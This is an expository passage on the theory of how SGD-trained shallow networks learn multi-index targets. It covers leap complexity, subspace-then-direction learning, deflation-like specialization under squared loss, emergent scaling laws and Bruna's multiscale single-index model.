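At d = 10,000, adding the term z₁z₂ to z₁z₂z₃z₄ lowers the estimated number of examples needed from 10¹² to about 10⁴. When a target has several leaps, the loss plateaus before each one and drops when the network fits the new product. In one experiment with d = 100, 300 neurons and η = 0.4, the target had leaps of 1, 4, 4 and 5, which took the network roughly d, d³, d³ and d⁴ steps.

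The proof covers less than the conjecture. It requires Gaussian inputs, hidden directions that lie along coordinate axes, and nested products that each add at least two to the degree. It also trains only the first layer, with output weights so small that the neurons do not affect each other. Because the output layer is not trained to reduce the error, the first-layer weights keep growing after they have found the hidden coordinates, as a single neuron's weights do under the correlation loss. Abbe and colleagues therefore cap the large weights and rescale the others. When both layers train together, the error vanishes once the network has found the coordinates, so the weights stop growing and need no cap.

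In the proof, a step size small enough for a leap of 4 makes a leap of 2 in the same target take about d² steps instead of d. Experiments with a constant step size show no such delay, and Abbe and colleagues do not know why.

For Gaussian inputs, the leap depends on the choice of axes. The target z₁ + z₂ + z₁z₂ looks like a staircase. But in the rotated coordinates u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2 it is

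√2 u₁ + ½(u₁² − 1) − ½(u₂² − 1),

and u₂ enters only through a polynomial of degree 2. Abbe and colleagues argue that the largest leap over all rotations, here 2, is what governs training.

The same rotation explains Saad and Solla's plateau. The sum of two erf functions contains a linear term in u₁, and the first term that involves u₂ is a multiple of u₁(u₂² − 1). Learning the average direction is therefore a leap of 1, and learning the difference between the teachers is a leap of 2. The overlap with the difference direction then grows exponentially from a small starting value, as it does for a single neuron with exponent 2, and the time this takes grows like log d. So the plateau is a second search, although erf has exponent 1.

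### Finding the subspace, then the directions

Suppose the target is a sum φ(z*₁) + … + φ(z*_P) of the same function over P perpendicular directions. If φ is the second Hermite polynomial h₂, the sum equals

(z*₁² + … + z*_P² − P)/√2,

which depends only on the length of the input's projection onto the hidden subspace. Rotating the P directions within the subspace gives the same target, so no algorithm can identify them individually. If φ also contains a term h_L of higher degree L, the rotation changes the target and the directions become identifiable.

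Ren and Lee show that online SGD uses the two terms of φ = h₂ + h_L one after the other. For a student neuron w of length 1, the ratio of its squared length inside the subspace to its squared length outside grows at least as fast as exp(4τ), where τ is time in units of 1/η. This ratio rises from about P/d to 1 within a time of ¼ log(d/P), which is about 1.2 for d = 10,000 and P = 100. During this phase, h₂ multiplies all P overlaps by the same factor, so their ratios hardly change, and the direction that starts with the largest overlap still has it at the end.

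The neuron then searches for a single direction, but within a space of dimension P. Its overlaps are now of order 1/√P instead of 1/√d, and the term h_L amplifies the largest one. The noise still comes from all d input dimensions. The whole process takes about dP^(L−1) examples, up to logarithmic factors, compared with about Pd^(L−1) without the h₂ term. With d = 10,000, P = 100 and L = 4, these counts are 10¹⁰ and 10¹⁴. The information exponent is 2 for every L, so it alone does not determine the first count.

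Ren and Lee train neurons of fixed length on the correlation loss, and nothing prevents two neurons from choosing the same direction. The XOR network described earlier is a small example. If four neurons each settle on one of four directions independently and with equal probability, they cover all four with probability 4!/4⁴ = 3/32, which gives the 29/32 chance of failure. With 100 directions chosen the same way, it takes about 520 neurons on average to cover them all. Ren and Lee therefore need a width of order P times logarithmic factors. They fit the output weights at the end by ridge regression, which sets how much each neuron contributes.

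### One neuron per direction

Under the squared loss, the network can avoid duplicates by itself. Ren, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks*, study the target a₁σ(z*₁) + … + a_Pσ(z*_P), where the strengths a_p are positive and may differ greatly. The activation is an even function with information exponent k > 2. The student's output is

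ŷ = Σ |wᵢ|² σ(wᵢ·x/|wᵢ|),

so the squared length of each weight vector doubles as its output weight. All weights train together, from a tiny starting length of d^(−C), where C is a large constant.

For σ = h₄, a student that follows a teacher of strength a obeys the one-neuron growth law for exponent 4,

dρ²/dt ≈ 8ηaρ⁴

until its alignment ρ is no longer small. The length of w has dropped out, because the gradient is proportional to |w| and so is the movement needed to turn w by a given angle. The alignment becomes large at about time 1/(8ηaρ₀²), where ρ₀ is its initial value. Meanwhile the squared length grows at the relative rate 4ηaρ⁴, which is negligible until the direction is right. It then rises quickly to a, and the loss drops by a²/2. The direction therefore emerges first and the length follows, as in the erf neuron's trajectory, but here the separation is much sharper.

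Once the student has the right length, its output cancels the term aσ(z*) in the error, so that term no longer pulls other neurons in the same direction. Ren and colleagues compare this to deflation, a method for decomposing tensors that subtracts each component after finding it. This cancellation also determines which student learns which teacher. The student and teacher with the largest value of a·ρ₀^(k−2) are matched first and set aside, and the same rule then applies to the remaining pairs. The students left over stay tiny. About P log P students are enough to learn all P directions. Under the correlation loss, nothing removes a strong direction after a neuron has found it, and the earlier analysis of these targets needed a number of neurons that grows exponentially in 1/a_min, where a_min is the smallest strength.

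Noise matters more when neurons compete than when one learns alone. A lone neuron that takes twice as long as expected still finds w*. With several neurons, the two best candidates for a teacher may differ only slightly in their initial alignment, and noise can change which one is ahead. Ren and colleagues therefore reduce the step size in proportion to the square of the typical gap between candidates. This multiplies the number of examples needed by a power of P but leaves the dependence on d unchanged, at d^(k−1). The theorem holds when P is at most a small power of d.

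### Many sudden drops add up to a smooth curve

Each direction appears suddenly, but many of them together can produce a smooth loss curve. If the strengths are a_p = p^(−β) with β > 1/2 and all starting alignments are equal, direction p appears at a time proportional to p^β. The remaining loss is proportional to the sum of a_q² over the directions q still missing. The table shows this for β = 1 and a very large number of directions.

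| Time (first direction = 1) | Directions found | Share of the initial loss left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 39% |
| 2 | 2 | 24% |
| 4 | 4 | 13% |
| 8 | 8 | 7.1% |
| 16 | 16 | 3.7% |

At late times, the loss falls as t^(−(2β−1)/β) until it reaches a floor of about m^(1−2β), where m is the number of students. When β = 1, doubling the training time halves the loss before it reaches the floor. Practitioners see similar power laws when they train large models on more data, and this calculation is one candidate explanation. It assumes that the target's strengths follow a power law.

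With a fixed number of examples, the step size can be larger if only the strongest directions have to emerge. The neurons that would have aligned with the weaker directions then stay small and unaligned. With the best step size for each number of examples n, the loss falls as n^(−(2β−1)/(2β)), or as 1/√n for β = 1. In simulations of gradient descent on the average loss, with d = 2,048, 1,024 directions and β = 0.8, the loss of the best network for each computing budget fell slightly faster than the predicted −1/3 power of the budget. Ren and colleagues attribute the difference to the finite number of directions.

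### Ordinary starting weights

These results assume weights so small that the network's output is negligible during the search. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Orthogonal Multi-Index Models Beyond Small Initialization*, start every neuron at a length of about 1, as practitioners do, so the output is comparable in size to the labels from the first step and the neurons interact throughout. The target sums an even activation, such as the absolute value, over r perpendicular directions. The student is the average of |wᵢ|²σ(wᵢ·x/|wᵢ|) over its m neurons.

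The loss falls in the order of the Hermite expansion. With time measured on the clock of gradient flow, the network fits

- the mean of the labels by a time of about 1/r,
- the terms of degree 2, which reveal the subspace, by a time of about 1,
- the terms of degree 4 and higher, which reveal the directions, by a time of about r.

Fitting the mean fixes the average squared length of the weight vectors at about r, because the mean of the output is proportional to that average. A single z² neuron also adjusts its length before it learns anything about w*. But with many neurons, the fixed total also means that squared length gained in one place must be lost in another. In the second stage, it moves from the d − r irrelevant directions into the hidden subspace. In the third, it moves from neurons that point between the hidden directions to neurons that point along one of them. Zhou and colleagues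 compare the equations to the Lotka–Volterra model of competing species. With small starting weights, by contrast, a neuron grows without hindering the others until it has fitted its direction.

The theorem concerns gradient flow with weight decay on a fixed set of slightly more than d³ examples, with a modified step size during one short interval. As printed, it also requires r/log² r to exceed log² d and r log² r to stay below log³ d, which is possible only if d has hundreds of thousands of digits. For networks of realistic size, the evidence is therefore the paper's simulation of plain gradient descent, which shows the same three stages with d = 100, r = 20, 250 neurons and 50,000 examples.

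### Directions that must be found together

In all these networks, the hidden directions are in one layer. *The Multiscale Single-Index Model*, a July 2026 paper by Bruna, puts them in successive layers. With two layers, the input is a d × d table of independent standard Gaussians, viewed as d patches of d numbers each. The first layer multiplies every patch by the same hidden vector θ₁ and applies an activation φ, producing d numbers. The second layer multiplies these by a second hidden vector θ₂ and applies φ again to produce the label. With K layers, the input has d^K numbers and there are K hidden vectors, each of length 1. The student has the same structure, and all its layers train at once with their weight vectors reset to length 1.

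The activation φ has information exponent 1, so either vector would be easy to find if the student already knew the other. It knows neither. Near a random start, the push on one layer's overlap is proportional to the product of the overlaps in all the other layers:

dmⱼ/dt ≈ ηλ × (product of mᵢ over all i ≠ j), for a constant λ > 0.

If the overlaps are all of similar size, this is the growth law for information exponent K. Bruna proves that online SGD on the correlation loss finds all the vectors with about d^(K−1) examples, up to logarithmic factors. The raw step size is of order d^(−K/2), as for a single neuron with exponent K. With K = 3 and d = 100, the input has a million coordinates and SGD needs about 10,000 examples. A spectral method, which estimates the vectors directly from averages of label times input, needs slightly more than d² examples for K = 3 or 4. It therefore needs fewer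 examples than SGD only from K = 4 on, where the saving is a factor of about d.

The theorem assumes a favourable start, in which the overlaps have the correct signs and are large enough. The probability of such a start does not shrink as d grows, so a fixed number of restarts will provide one. However, the probability shrinks as K grows. For example, three random overlaps are all positive in only one start out of eight. The theorem also assumes that no coordinate of a hidden vector is much larger than 1/√d, which keeps the numbers passed from one layer to the next close to Gaussian.

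Training is harder under the squared loss, for the same reason that the spherical ReLU student failed on inputs with unequal variances. The average of ½ŷ² now varies among weight vectors of length 1, and its slope at a random start is of order 1/√d. The useful signal is of order d^(−(K−1)/2). For K = 3 and d = 10,000, the signal is about 0.0001 and the slope is about 0.01, so the search fails.

With two layers, the signal and the disturbance are of similar size. Dai and Bruna settled this case in a companion paper that shares the title *The Multiscale Single-Index Model*. Each overlap grows at a rate proportional to the other, so their sum grows exponentially while their difference shrinks, and the two overlaps become large together. They show that the disturbance does not stop this growth by tracking the sum of the cubed weights, which gives a tighter bound than the largest weight does.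 Once the overlaps reach about d^(−1/4), the disturbance is negligible. From a random start, the student reaches weak recovery with about d(log d)² examples, and then an error of ε with about d log(1/ε) more. If φ has information exponent 2 or higher, each push has a further small factor that makes it smaller than the disturbance, and in their simulations the student did not learn.
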